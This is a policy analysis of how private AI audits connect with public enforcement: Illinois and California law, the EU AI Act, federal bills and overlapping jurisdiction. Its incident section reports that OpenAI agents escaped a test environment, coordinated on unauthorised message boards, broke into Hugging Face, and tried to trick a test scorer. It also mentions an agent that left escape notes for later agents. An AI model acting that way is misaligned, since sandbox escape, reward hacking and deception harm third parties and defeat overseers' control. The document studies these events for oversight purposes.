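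Despite this weakness, Illinois makes private audits and public enforcement complements. A developer that breaks its own framework violates the Act, so an honest audit report that describes a material deviation is evidence of a violation. New York City's hiring law lacked this connection. The attorney general's office probably lacks the staff to examine every developer's internal controls each year, so the audits are useful to it. Developers have reason to take the audits seriously because the office can sue.

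Whether audits complement public enforcement depends on the attorney general, who alone can sue for these penalties and has no duty to respond to an adverse report. The Emergency Management Agency at least has a way to fund its reading of the reports, since fees on large developers cover the cost of administering the Act. Developers must also send the agency summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months, which gives it evidence that doesn't pass through the auditor. An official could compare these summaries with the audit report and ask about any differences.

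A developer that skips its audit faces a penalty of at most $1 million for a first violation. Brundage and colleagues estimated that a level 2 audit would cost at least that much, so a developer that cared only about money might prefer the first penalty to a thorough audit. A cheaper level 1 audit would probably satisfy the Act, so most developers have reason to choose it. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls the audit a significant step beyond the other states' laws. The duty to be audited is such a step, but the companies that pay for the audits largely decide how thorough they are.

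### California regulates the auditors

The version of SB 813 that AI Frontiers criticised, with its protection from lawsuits, did not become law. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) summarises the earlier drafts. In one, the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models, and developers of certified models would have gained a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. A later draft replaced the attorney general with a new state commission and dropped the presumption. Governor Gavin Newsom signed a version without certification, commission or presumption on 9 September 2026.

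The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to decide how an auditor can qualify as an independent verification organization and when it should lose that status. The agency must consider the auditor's expertise, staff, conflicts of interest and independence from the company it assesses. Grounds for suspension include misleading the agency, poor documentation and lapses in cybersecurity. As in Illinois, the company may pay its auditor as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

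The companion law, AB 1405, covers auditors more generally. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) explains that from 2029 only registered auditors may sell or conduct a "covered" AI audit in the state. Members of the public can report an auditor's misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. According to Mondaq, auditors may not review their own earlier work and must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years.

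The legislature weakened one safeguard in AB 1405. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, but the enacted law bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for the developer can therefore write a favorable report and apply soon after the audit ends. In AI, the prospect of such a job is probably the strongest temptation for auditors to be lenient, because developers pay far more than evaluators do.

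A "covered" audit assesses the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. This definition is narrow enough that METR may not need to register to measure a model's time horizon, since that tests the model rather than the company's controls. An earlier draft was broader. The California State Assembly committee's analysis of that draft described covered audits as also including assessments against an "advanced safety standard".

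Illinois requires audits but does not set qualifications for auditors, which California will do without requiring audits. A developer could hire a Californian IVO for its Illinois audit. Because the two states' framework duties are so similar, one audit might serve for both. SB 813 encourages this by requiring the agency to accept, where practicable, reports that auditors wrote for similar requirements elsewhere. Sharing an audit saves money, but it also means that one careless auditor could mislead both states.

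### A missing link in California

California's attorney general enforces the state's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, and can seek up to $1 million per violation. The law requires large developers to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents, but it does not require private audits. Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies verify their claims.

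SB 813 and AB 1405 add private auditors without connecting them to the attorney general, who enforces SB 53. The auditor's report goes to the company that commissioned it. An IVO must report to the agency and the legislature every year on its own methods, funding and governance, but not on what it found at any developer. A developer that ignores its own framework for six months has broken SB 53, but if an IVO discovers this, neither new law requires the IVO or the developer to tell the attorney general.

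The rule that auditors keep their records for ten years could give enforcers some access to what auditors find. An attorney general who is already investigating a developer could subpoena its auditor's files, which would include the deficiencies the auditor found and the remedies it proposed. This helps after an accident or a whistleblower's complaint, but it does much less to reveal violations that nobody has noticed, which is what enforcers most need auditors for.

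The laws also leave the legal effect of an audit unclear. If somebody sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an auditor examined it under the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. According to Mondaq, courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, but the clause's exact meaning is unclear. The clause refers to the fact of the audit, not its result, so a developer could cite an audit that went badly. The injured person's lawyer would presumably then ask to see the report. A developer that expects this may prefer to have no report, as many New York employers seem to have preferred under the hiring law.

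California's two layers, private audits and public enforcement, are neither complements nor substitutes by design. If the attorney general never sees the audits, better audits don't make enforcement more valuable. Audits could still displace some enforcement in practice, because an official who hears that a developer has a state-designated verifier may decide that someone competent is already checking the developer.

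### What California's advisers want

Nine days after signing these laws, Newsom brought forward their deadlines in *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which cites AI agents that had defeated their developers' security protocols. The new deadlines are 1 May 2027 for the IVO criteria and 1 December 2027 for the main work on the registry, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

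In the order, Newsom also asked for advice on further legislation, some of it resembling a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He asked whether developers should have verifiers on site, whether outsiders should verify their safety frameworks, and whether the state should require a "kill switch" for dangerous models.

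California officials wrote the November report *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* in consultation with outside experts, according to *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (UA.News, citing the Anadolu Agency). The report proposes that the state set mandatory standards for safety, security and transparency. Licensed IVOs would turn these standards into tests, assess developers continuously and give regulators their unredacted findings. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) adds that the testing would cover training and development as well as deployment.

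This closely resembles Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets, and Gillian Hadfield was one of the four outside experts. But the state would have much more power than in most plans for private governance. If there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, or of a serious risk that people would lose control of a model, officials could order the developer to stop it immediately. The developer could challenge the order in court, and officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate what had happened.

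Auditors and enforcers would be complements under this plan. Officials can't order a shutdown without compelling evidence, and an IVO working at the company would often be the first outside party to have it. The IVO's warning would also be more useful than it is today, because officials could act on it within hours.

The shutdown power gives developers more reason to influence their auditors. Kofman and Lawarrée showed that a heavier punishment raises the bribe a manager may offer. A developer would do a great deal to avoid losing its main product for a month, and an IVO would know that it could lose a client by writing an alarming report. Rif Saurous of METR told a Californian Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The more power the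 state has over developers, the more reason it has to choose the auditors itself, but the advisers recommended only that California consider having officials assign evaluations.

Their plan for raising money, however, may give developers a small incentive to choose shallower audits. They would put a surcharge on the fees that developers pay to auditors and spend it on CalCompute, a public cloud computing project. If the surcharge were 10%, a deep audit priced at $1 million would cost the developer $1.1 million, and a shallow one priced at $300,000 would cost $330,000. The difference between them would grow from $700,000 to $770,000. A flat annual fee for each developer would avoid this.

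Other recommendations would give the state evidence that doesn't depend on auditors. Developers would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident. They would also have to report more kinds of incident, which would be a substantial change because SB 53 currently sets a high bar for what counts. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and whistleblower protections would extend to contractors and former employees.

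None of this is law. Legislators could begin proposing bills on 7 December 2026, and Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, will probably be the one to sign or veto them. Any law would also need to state what happens when an IVO reports a serious but not imminent danger. Emergency shutdowns suit a model that is about to escape human control but are a poor response to a developer whose security is getting worse each quarter.

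### New York and Connecticut

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature amended the act after the governor signed it, so early summaries can mislead. The final version does not require audits, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* confirms that New York has no equivalent to the Illinois audit requirement. The act requires developers to publish their frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. An office in the state's Department of Financial Services oversees the system, and the attorney general can sue.

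New York can therefore put all of its effort into public enforcement, and its officials have no auditor whose work they might trust too much. The weakness of this approach is that officials start with what the developer tells them. The department supervises banks and insurers and has long experience with companies that are not fully truthful, but it has little experience with AI models. Developers can mention outside evaluations in their disclosures, and New York officials may well read Illinois audit reports once those are public, so New York could benefit from private audits that its own law doesn't require.

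Connecticut has chosen to pilot independent verification organizations. A pilot makes sense when nobody knows how well such organizations work, but it needs something to compare them with. Back-checks or planted flaws would provide that comparison at modest extra cost.

### The European Union can send its own evaluators

In the EU, the public enforcer can also do the testing. Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model when the information it has requested from the developer isn't enough to judge compliance with the Act. The office can also evaluate a model, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists, to investigate a "systemic" risk, meaning one that could cause serious harm across the EU.

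The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the evaluation on its behalf. It can demand access to the model through an ordinary interface or other technical means, including source code, and can fine a developer that refuses. Stein and colleagues would accept government-appointed auditors of this kind for critical checks. But the experts must be independent of every AI provider, not just the one they are examining. On a strict reading, this would exclude some of the most experienced evaluators, because developers have hired them.

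The Commission can then require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit would be €600 million. In Illinois, the largest penalty for a first violation is $1 million.

The Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the Act, gives private evaluators a role. Its safety and security chapter commits developers to having qualified independent external evaluators test their most powerful models, in addition to the developers' own tests. Developers choose the evaluators and must send the AI Office a report on each model, with any available reports from the external evaluators or an explanation of why there was no external evaluation.

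Under one of the two exemptions, a developer doesn't need external evaluators if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Among other things, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, and the developer must foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm. The exemption is sensible for a small update, and it shouldn't be available for a model more capable than anything before it. But the developer makes the comparison, and benchmark scores can depend heavily on how they are counted, as METR's did for GPT-5.6 Sol.

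The other exemption applies if the developer looks for qualified evaluators early enough and can't find any. The Code's example of a proper search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. A developer that uses this exemption must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. Because there are so few evaluators, developers could often qualify in good faith. But a developer could also qualify by offering terms that no good evaluator would accept, such as two weeks of access and a veto over publication. The AI Office should therefore ask to see the terms offered as well as the outcome of the search.

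The European rules make private and public evaluators complements in one way and substitutes in another. The AI Office can learn of a danger from an external evaluator's report and use the report to decide which model to test. It can then act on a finding that the evaluator could only publish. But a convincing report may also give the AI Office the information it lacked, which removes one of its two grounds for evaluating a model itself. That saves public money if the report is accurate. If the report is reassuring but inaccurate, the AI Office has repeated BaFin's mistake of relying on a private body without knowing how good that body is.

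The AI Office doesn't have to make that mistake, because the Act lets it investigate systemic risks even when the paperwork looks complete. If it occasionally investigated models with clean external reports, it could find out which evaluators deserve its trust. This would be close to a back-check.

Developers that don't sign the Code must still comply with the Act and show that they do in some other way. Meta declined to sign in 2025, so the AI Office may need its own evaluators most for companies that haven't committed to bringing in outside evaluators.

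### Bills and an order in Washington

Under President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, the federal government has a voluntary arrangement for testing models before release. Developers can refuse, and those with the most to hide have the most reason to, so the government could test several safe models and miss a dangerous one. The American center's more than 40 evaluations suggest that voluntary access is still useful, but they can't show how the withheld models would have performed.

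The American AI Security Act would have the National Security Agency review models before release, replacing private evaluators for this task. This fits the argument that a public body should run classified cyber tests, but nobody would check the agency's tests unless Congress added an outside assessor, such as a federally funded research center. Private evaluators could still test the same models, but they wouldn't know which dangers the NSA had already tested for, since its results would presumably be secret.

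The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would rely more on private bodies. Large developers would need audits, and very large ones would need licensed IVOs. This would combine Illinois's duty to have an audit with California's vetting of auditors, at least for the companies likely to have the most dangerous models. But the top tier would contain very few companies, so each IVO would depend heavily on keeping its clients, and the threat of losing its licence would be weak.

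The two bills could work together, with the NSA testing for the few dangers that can only be assessed with secret information and IVOs examining how companies manage the rest. To complement the IVO's work, the NSA would need to tell a cleared member of the IVO's staff what it had found, so that the IVO could check whether the developer had fixed the problems.

Both are still bills, and either will lapse if Congress hasn't enacted it by the time the new Congress sits in January 2027. Illinois's emergency agency can designate a federal law that developers may follow instead of the state's, as long as the federal law's audit and incident-reporting requirements are at least substantially equivalent. The federal law needn't require developers to report incidents to Illinois, so the state could have to rely on federal officials to notice a problem and pass it on.

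## What happens when several authorities can act against the same developer?

A developer that offers one model everywhere can face many authorities at once. By the end of November 2026, OpenAI faced an FTC investigation, a subpoena from Alabama, and separate lawsuits from California, Florida and a group of eight states. Lawyers call it overlapping jurisdiction when two or more authorities have power over the same conduct. Like auditors and enforcers, these authorities can make one another's work more or less valuable.

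### Backstops and bottlenecks

Agencies in American government often have overlapping powers. *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip* cites an estimate that the average law gives power to almost three executive agencies, and notes that agencies do most of their joint policymaking voluntarily. Food safety involves fifteen agencies, according to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship. *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi, 2012) argues that merging agencies or removing some of their functions wouldn't solve the problems of overlap. It favors managing overlap through legal duties to consult, formal agreements between agencies, and joint policymaking.

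The main benefit of overlap is that one authority can act when another is captured or idle. This could matter for the FTC, which in April 2026 had only two of its five seats filled because President Trump had fired the Democratic commissioners. Lima-Strong (2026), in *Transcript*, reports that its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told senators the agency must "not become the general all-purpose AI regulator". Ferguson denied that the White House had asked him to take up or drop particular cases, but if it ever did, state attorneys general could still act.

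Authorities with overlapping powers also bring different expertise. The FTC knows how to prove that a company misled its customers, while the EU's AI Office can examine the model itself.

Overlapping authority also keeps companies from picking a lenient regulator. Camacho and Glicksman (2019), in *Differentiating Coordination and Overlap in Banking Regulation*, distinguished how many authorities have power from whether they work together. They argued that when Congress reformed bank regulation, it chose better coordination without considering more overlap, which might have stopped banks from choosing the weakest regulator as their only one. Although an AI developer can't choose its attorney general, it can lobby for a law that gives the most lenient enforcer sole authority.

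The costs depend on how a law divides power among agencies. Gersen (2014), in *Administrative Law Goes to Wall Street*, examined such arrangements in the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 US financial reform. In "either-or enforcement", either of two agencies can bring a case, but not both. In "mother-may-I" schemes, one agency needs another's consent.

Either-or rules and consent rules both reduce duplication, but they can also protect a developer from the more determined enforcer. Under an either-or rule, one agency's minor suit over a misleading privacy policy could prevent a second agency from bringing a serious case over unsafe testing. A consent rule is even riskier if the agency that must consent has been captured by industry.

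Agencies may also fight over who is in charge. The Federalist Society's *“Agency vs. Agency,” and Other Problems of Overlapping Jurisdiction* describes such a dispute, in which the federal energy regulator and the futures regulator litigated against each other.

### Who found the Hugging Face break-in?

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

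| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, then resumes testing once it has made repairs |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face, which has detected the break-in itself, discloses it and says it has told law enforcement |
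| 19–21 July | An OpenAI security alert leads staff to the agents; OpenAI connects them to the break-in and discloses its role |
| 29 July | OpenAI announces a private investigation by METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group |
| 3 August | Fifteen state attorneys general write to OpenAI |
| 20 August | Alabama issues a subpoena, which it announces four days later |
| 26 August | OpenAI, and METR with Redwood, publish separate reports |
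| September | Senator Josh Hawley opens an inquiry into the breach |
| 30 September | The FTC confirms that it is investigating AI companies |
| Mid-October | The FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic |

Hugging Face, the victim, gave the first public warning. It didn't know whose models had attacked it, and no authority could have told it. OpenAI had the earliest clues, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know what another team had seen in May. An outside auditor with access to both teams might have connected the outage to what was seen in May, but no auditor had that job.

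The FTC's inquiry reportedly began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, so it isn't causally linked to the others. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, relays a report that the inquiry had been under way for months by the end of September, and adds that the FTC hadn't said whether it had found any violations.

Hugging Face noticed the intruders within days, but in the Australian Medicare portal case, the government learned of an intrusion only months after it happened. Authorities cannot act on an intrusion they don't know about, and giving more of them jurisdiction does not by itself help any of them find out.

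In late August, the European Commission requested information about external evaluations and other subjects, which it could do without a victim coming forward. The EU had begun enforcing the AI Act that month, so the requests may have had nothing to do with Hugging Face. An enforcer can use such requests to learn which developers let outsiders test their models, but is less likely to uncover an intrusion that the developer has missed.

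### What METR and Redwood could see

The private investigators saw much that no government had seen. beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces METR's statement that two of its staff and a Redwood researcher worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. According to Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, OpenAI let them talk to staff and gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning.

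Those transcripts changed what was known about the attack's scale and motive. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part, when people had assumed one or two. The attorneys general had written of a single "agent" that wanted to steal an answer key. METR and Redwood read the agents' reasoning and found that the most common motive for joining the attack was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked in order to trick it. A lawyer with a subpoena could have obtained the same transcripts, but few attorneys general employ anyone who could have made sense of them in six days.

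OpenAI decided what the investigators could look into. Their agreement covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. Nearly all their data came from 7 to 13 July, although the agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. According to Greenblatt, the investigation did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, or whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were any good. An enforcer would need to know these things to judge whether OpenAI took reasonable care.

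Commenters on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation* pointed out further limits, some taken from the full report. The investigators couldn't query the main model involved, which OpenAI had also barred its own researchers from using. They took no payment, but OpenAI covered the cost of their AI analysis, which would have been about $400,000 at its list prices. Much of that analysis relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had played a small part in the attack. The investigators also had to correct an AI analyst's summary that didn't make clear that an agent had behaved deceptively.

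To its credit, OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and invited the team back twice when the data proved inadequate. One commenter wanted access closer to what American air-crash investigators have, required by law after serious incidents. The commenters are mostly anonymous, but the limits they described are real, and a company's goodwill is a poor basis for investigating it when it may face penalties.

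### What the enforcers could demand

The 15 state attorneys general (2026) had no such limits on their questions. They asked OpenAI to preserve material on any earlier intrusion by its models, on staff concerns about testing, and on an agent that had reportedly left notes telling later agents how to escape their restrictions. Governments can also demand evidence from victims. OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents had used four accounts on four other online services, and an enforcer could ask those companies what happened instead of relying on OpenAI's summary.

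An enforcer can compare companies too, whereas METR could do so only if each company agreed. The FTC sent its demands to both OpenAI and Anthropic, and CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency planned to send others to third parties. UA.News' *US FTC demands testimony from Anthropic executives* reports that the FTC later asked Anthropic's executives to testify.

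But the enforcers began with very little information of their own. The attorneys general based their letter of 3 August on press reports, OpenAI's public statements and Hugging Face's technical account. Alabama's subpoena then defined the "July 2026 Intrusion" partly by reference to an OpenAI blog post (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). This is a sensible way to ensure that both sides mean the same events, though OpenAI had chosen which events to describe.

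Their legal powers also didn't fit the incident well. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* notes that the subpoena cites one section of the state's consumer protection law and no privacy or data-breach statute. The FTC is also looking into possible harm to consumers. But the break-in happened during an internal test, and the immediate victim was another company. To win under consumer law, an enforcer would have to connect careless testing with something unfair or deceptive that OpenAI did to the public. The number of enforcers is therefore a poor measure of how well the law covers a danger, because several can share power over the same kind of violation while none has clear power over the conduct that worries them.

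### Did any enforcer use the private report?

Nobody has shown publicly that an enforcer relied on METR and Redwood's findings. The letter of 3 August and the subpoena of 20 August came before their report was published. The FTC's October subpoenas came afterwards, but it isn't clear from accounts of them whether officials used the report. They may well have, since it was free to read and 91 pages long, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The timing alone is not evidence that private auditing helped public enforcement in this case.

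The findings could also have reached officials through OpenAI. In August the company promised to share its own technical report with the relevant government authorities, according to KQ2's *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack* (2026). METR and Redwood's work partly informed that report, but neither group saw it before publication or checked its claims. An official who received only that report would have seen their findings only as the company under investigation presented them.

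Alabama could easily have improved the sequence by waiting a week. Its lawyers could then have asked for the transcripts from May and June, a period that METR and Redwood had mostly been unable to examine. They could still ask for them in a second demand. The private report would then complement the subpoena by showing officials where to find the unexamined evidence. Records can disappear during a delay, so the attorneys general were right to send their preservation request first.

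### Duplicate and conflicting demands

Fifteen states signed a single letter, which spared OpenAI from answering each state separately. This voluntary coordination didn't last long. Seventeen days later, Alabama issued its own subpoena with sixteen requests. A coalition of states had already been questioning OpenAI on a wide range of topics since at least June, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026), and Florida had sued over ChatGPT that month. Florida sought a temporary injunction in September, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026).

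These inquiries don't all concern the same conduct, so they duplicate less work than a list of them suggests. Where they overlap, the same few engineers may have to explain the same logs to several sets of lawyers. A shared archive of records would help, as long as each authority could still request more records.

One of Alabama's requests could discourage OpenAI's staff from raising safety concerns, a worse side effect than paperwork. According to The Next Web, Alabama wants the names of all staff who have ever voiced safety worries about testing any of OpenAI's models. The letter Alabama signed earlier that month demanded protection for whistleblowers, and investigators do need to know whom to interview. But an engineer who expects to be named to state lawyers may keep quiet, including when a private auditor asks. Enforcement would then crowd out auditing by making the auditor's interviews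 less useful. It would be safer to request the concerns first, and the names only where an investigator needs them.

Authorities can also make conflicting demands of a developer. The fifteen attorneys general asked OpenAI to stop all internal tests in which models attempt advanced cyberattacks until it could show that it can run them safely. The EU expects developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce the risk of cyber offence, which seems hard to do without such tests. The attorneys general's letter wasn't a binding order, and it made an exception for controlled testing, so OpenAI could satisfy both. If a state had obtained an unconditional injunction against such tests, OpenAI might have had to choose between violating it and releasing a model whose abilities it hadn't measured.

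### Federal law and a lead agency

Congress could reduce the overlap through pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. A federal "ceiling" would replace state rules, while a "floor" would set a minimum that states could exceed. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only less stringent state AI laws. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, hadn't yet agreed to the changes.

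A federal ceiling gives developers one set of rules, but it removes the states as a backstop, which is a serious loss if the remaining enforcer has two commissioners and a chairman who is wary of regulating AI. A floor keeps the backstop but creates a harder legal question, because "less stringent" has no obvious meaning when laws differ in several ways. Suppose the federal law requires licensed auditors and allows ten days for incident reports, while a state law requires reports within three days but doesn't require licensed auditors. A court would have to compare the laws provision by provision, or strike down a useful reporting rule because the state's audit rule was weaker.

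Either kind of pre-emption might leave much of the current overlap in place. The attorneys general relied on consumer protection and privacy statutes that apply to companies of every kind. A federal law that overrode only state AI laws wouldn't necessarily affect those statutes.

A less drastic option is to let every authority keep its powers but appoint one to lead. The lead agency would collect the evidence, deal with the developer and share what it found. The danger is that the other authorities might be left waiting for the lead agency to finish, as BaFin was when it waited for a panel in the Wirecard case. A deadline would limit this danger. For example, the other authorities could hold off for 90 days and then proceed on their own unless the lead agency had filed a case or explained why it hadn't.

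Washington's new Super Intelligence Force isn't a promising candidate. Crowell & Moring list Ferguson among the group's four leaders and describe its task as coordinating federal policy and writing a report within 120 days. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* says the group seems more concerned with American leadership in the industry than with regulation. Ferguson therefore helps promote the companies his agency is investigating. He may keep the two jobs separate, but a state would be unwise to drop its own case on that assumption.

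Within Congress, too, some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite. Hawley's party will lose its Senate majority in January, so his inquiry may depend on Democrats taking it up. Democrats have signalled interest in how AI companies disclose safety incidents.

Elections will also replace some of the state officials. Democrats won the attorney general's office in Iowa, Kansas and Texas, which had all signed the August letter. The new officials may have other priorities, but Alabama's subpoena doesn't depend on them. Having several authorities is most useful as a backstop in cases like this, because no single election or appointment can end every investigation.

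### One audit for every regulator

Regulators could also agree to accept the same audit, an arrangement called mutual recognition. California's new law already moves toward this. Suppose five jurisdictions each require an audit that costs $1 million, misses a serious flaw 20% of the time, and wrongly reports one in a sound system 5% of the time. The developer uses the same model in all five, so a flaw gets fixed if any one audit finds it. If the audits' errors are independent, the results are as follows.

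| Separate audits | Total cost | Chance that a serious flaw escapes everyone | Chance of at least one false alarm about a sound system |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, accepted everywhere | $1 million | 20% | 5% |
| Two | $2 million | 4% | 10% |
| Five | $5 million | 0.03% | 23% |

If all five regulators accept the same audit, this saves $4 million, but they all miss any flaw that the audit misses. Adding a second audit provides most of the improvement. Extra audits add less if the auditors have the same blind spots. Suppose each auditor misses 20% of all flaws, and 10% of all flaws are invisible to every auditor. Then 11% escape two audits and 10% escape five, so the last three are hardly worth paying for. The five regulators would do better to share the cost of two audits that use different methods, with a different regulator choosing each auditor.

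Authorities that recognize the same audit can all inherit its omissions as well as its errors. METR and Redwood's report is careful work, and authorities in several countries could reasonably use it. But if they all treated it as a complete investigation of the incident, they would all neglect what it leaves out, namely May, June and OpenAI's safeguards. A regulator that accepts another party's audit should therefore state which of its own questions the audit answered, and investigate the rest.

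### When findings conflict

Separate investigations of the same incident will sometimes reach different conclusions. OpenAI named agents' attempts to look up solutions online as a primary driver of the break-in, while METR and Redwood put more weight on attempts to trick the scorer. OpenAI also described that second motive, so the accounts differ mainly in emphasis, but the difference still affects what a regulator might order. Hiding the solutions better would address the first motive, but it wouldn't stop agents that already had the answer and were trying to make their cheating look legitimate.

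American courts have some experience with agencies that disagree. Public Citizen's *Sharkey on Agency Coordination in Consumer Protection* summarises a proposal by the law professor Catherine Sharkey that a court reviewing one agency's interpretation should ask the other relevant agencies for their views. This could work for AI in disputes about what a law means, but a judge is less able to help when two technical teams disagree about why a model did something.

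When two teams reach different conclusions, each should first have to disclose which records it used, which model versions it tested and what the developer withheld. Many disagreements will turn out to come from different evidence, and the teams can then examine the missing records together. If they still disagree, they should publish both conclusions and describe a test that would help decide between them. Regulators needn't wait for the result when the possible harm is severe. They could impose the stricter team's precautions for a fixed period, after which these would lapse unless new evidence supported them.

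Some disagreements between regulators should remain. Two regulators can accept the same facts and reach different decisions because one enforces a law against misleading the public and the other enforces a law requiring developers to reduce serious risks. If both found that OpenAI was honest about its tests, OpenAI would be cleared under the first law but could still have broken the second.

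## How can audits be tied to enforcement?

Audits strengthen enforcement only if the findings reach the enforcer and the enforcer knows how far to trust them. Both depend on rules about who hires the auditor, who reads the report, who checks the auditor's work and how much weight a good result carries in court.

### Knowing where to look

Suppose AI developers have made 100 safety claims, of which 10 are false, and an enforcer has enough staff to check 10 of the 100. If it picks claims at random, it will find one false claim on average.

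Suppose auditors have also examined all 100 claims and flagged 80% of the false ones and 10% of the true ones. They have then flagged 17 claims, 8 of them false. An enforcer that uses all ten checks on flagged claims will find about 4.7 false ones with the same staff. If the auditors tell only the developers which claims they flagged, the enforcer will again find only one.

An enforcer that checks only flagged claims learns nothing about the 83 that the auditors passed, although two of them are false. A developer with a lenient auditor could then lie without being caught. Reserving two of the ten checks for passed claims lowers the expected number of false claims found to about 3.8, but gives the enforcer some test of the auditors.

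The two reserved checks are a weak test of the auditors. In a year, they have about a 5% chance of turning up a false claim with these auditors, and about a 17% chance with careless auditors who flagged only 20% of false claims. Over five years, the chances rise to 22% and 61%. Finding a false claim is therefore some evidence that the auditors are careless, but a clean record proves little. The checks also put only modest pressure on developers. Each claim that passed the audit has about a 1 in 41 chance of being checked, so for these checks to deter lying, the fine for a false claim would have to be more than 41 times what the developer gains from it. A sensible enforcer would check the claims where a lie would be most dangerous, and add more checks if its budget allowed.

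### Should auditors have to report what they find?

The simplest way to get auditors' serious findings to the enforcer is to require auditors to report them. The FRONTIER Act would have verifiers report to federal overseers, according to AI Frontiers. The best evidence for such duties comes from tax. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a review of how audits work in other fields, cites research showing that people are far more likely to pay the tax they owe if banks and employers report their income than if they report it themselves. But a bank has little stake in the figure it reports, while an AI auditor has to make a judgement about a developer it may want to work for again.

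American securities law has a gentler version. An accountant who discovers a serious illegal act first reports it to the company's management and board. If they don't deal with it, the company has one business day to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). If the company doesn't, the accountant must.

The main objection to requiring auditors to report to enforcers is that it will make developers less candid. An engineer might describe a near miss to an auditor who will help fix the cause, but not to one who has to tell the attorney general. Lawyers would sit in on interviews, and staff would write less down. An auditor who keeps findings confidential could therefore find more problems and persuade the developer to fix more of them.

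Whether mandatory reporting works better than confidential auditing depends on how often developers act on private advice. Suppose a confidential auditor finds 60% of violations and the developer fixes half of those, or 30% of the total. With mandatory reporting, the developer fixes 90% of what the auditor finds, because an enforcer is watching. Reporting then leads to more fixes as long as the auditor still finds over a third of violations, so developers would have to become much less candid with auditors before confidentiality worked better. If developers already fixed nearly everything that auditors told them about privately, even a small loss of candour would make reporting worse. Nobody has published the real figures for AI.

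Confidentiality doesn't guarantee candour either. In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three employees and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones. This is one side's account, but keeping findings from the government does nothing to reduce employees' fear of their employer.

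Developers would be more candid with auditors who had to report only likely violations and uncontrolled dangers to the enforcer and could keep minor faults confidential. The enforcer could also reduce penalties for problems that a developer discloses and repairs promptly, as the US Environmental Protection Agency does for companies that audit themselves. An auditor with a legal right to see logs and documents depends less on what people choose to say.

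A duty to report may also lead nervous auditors to flag too much. If they flagged 30% of true claims instead of 10% in the example above, there would be 35 flagged claims, and ten checks would find only 2.3 false ones on average. The duty therefore needs a fairly clear definition of "serious".

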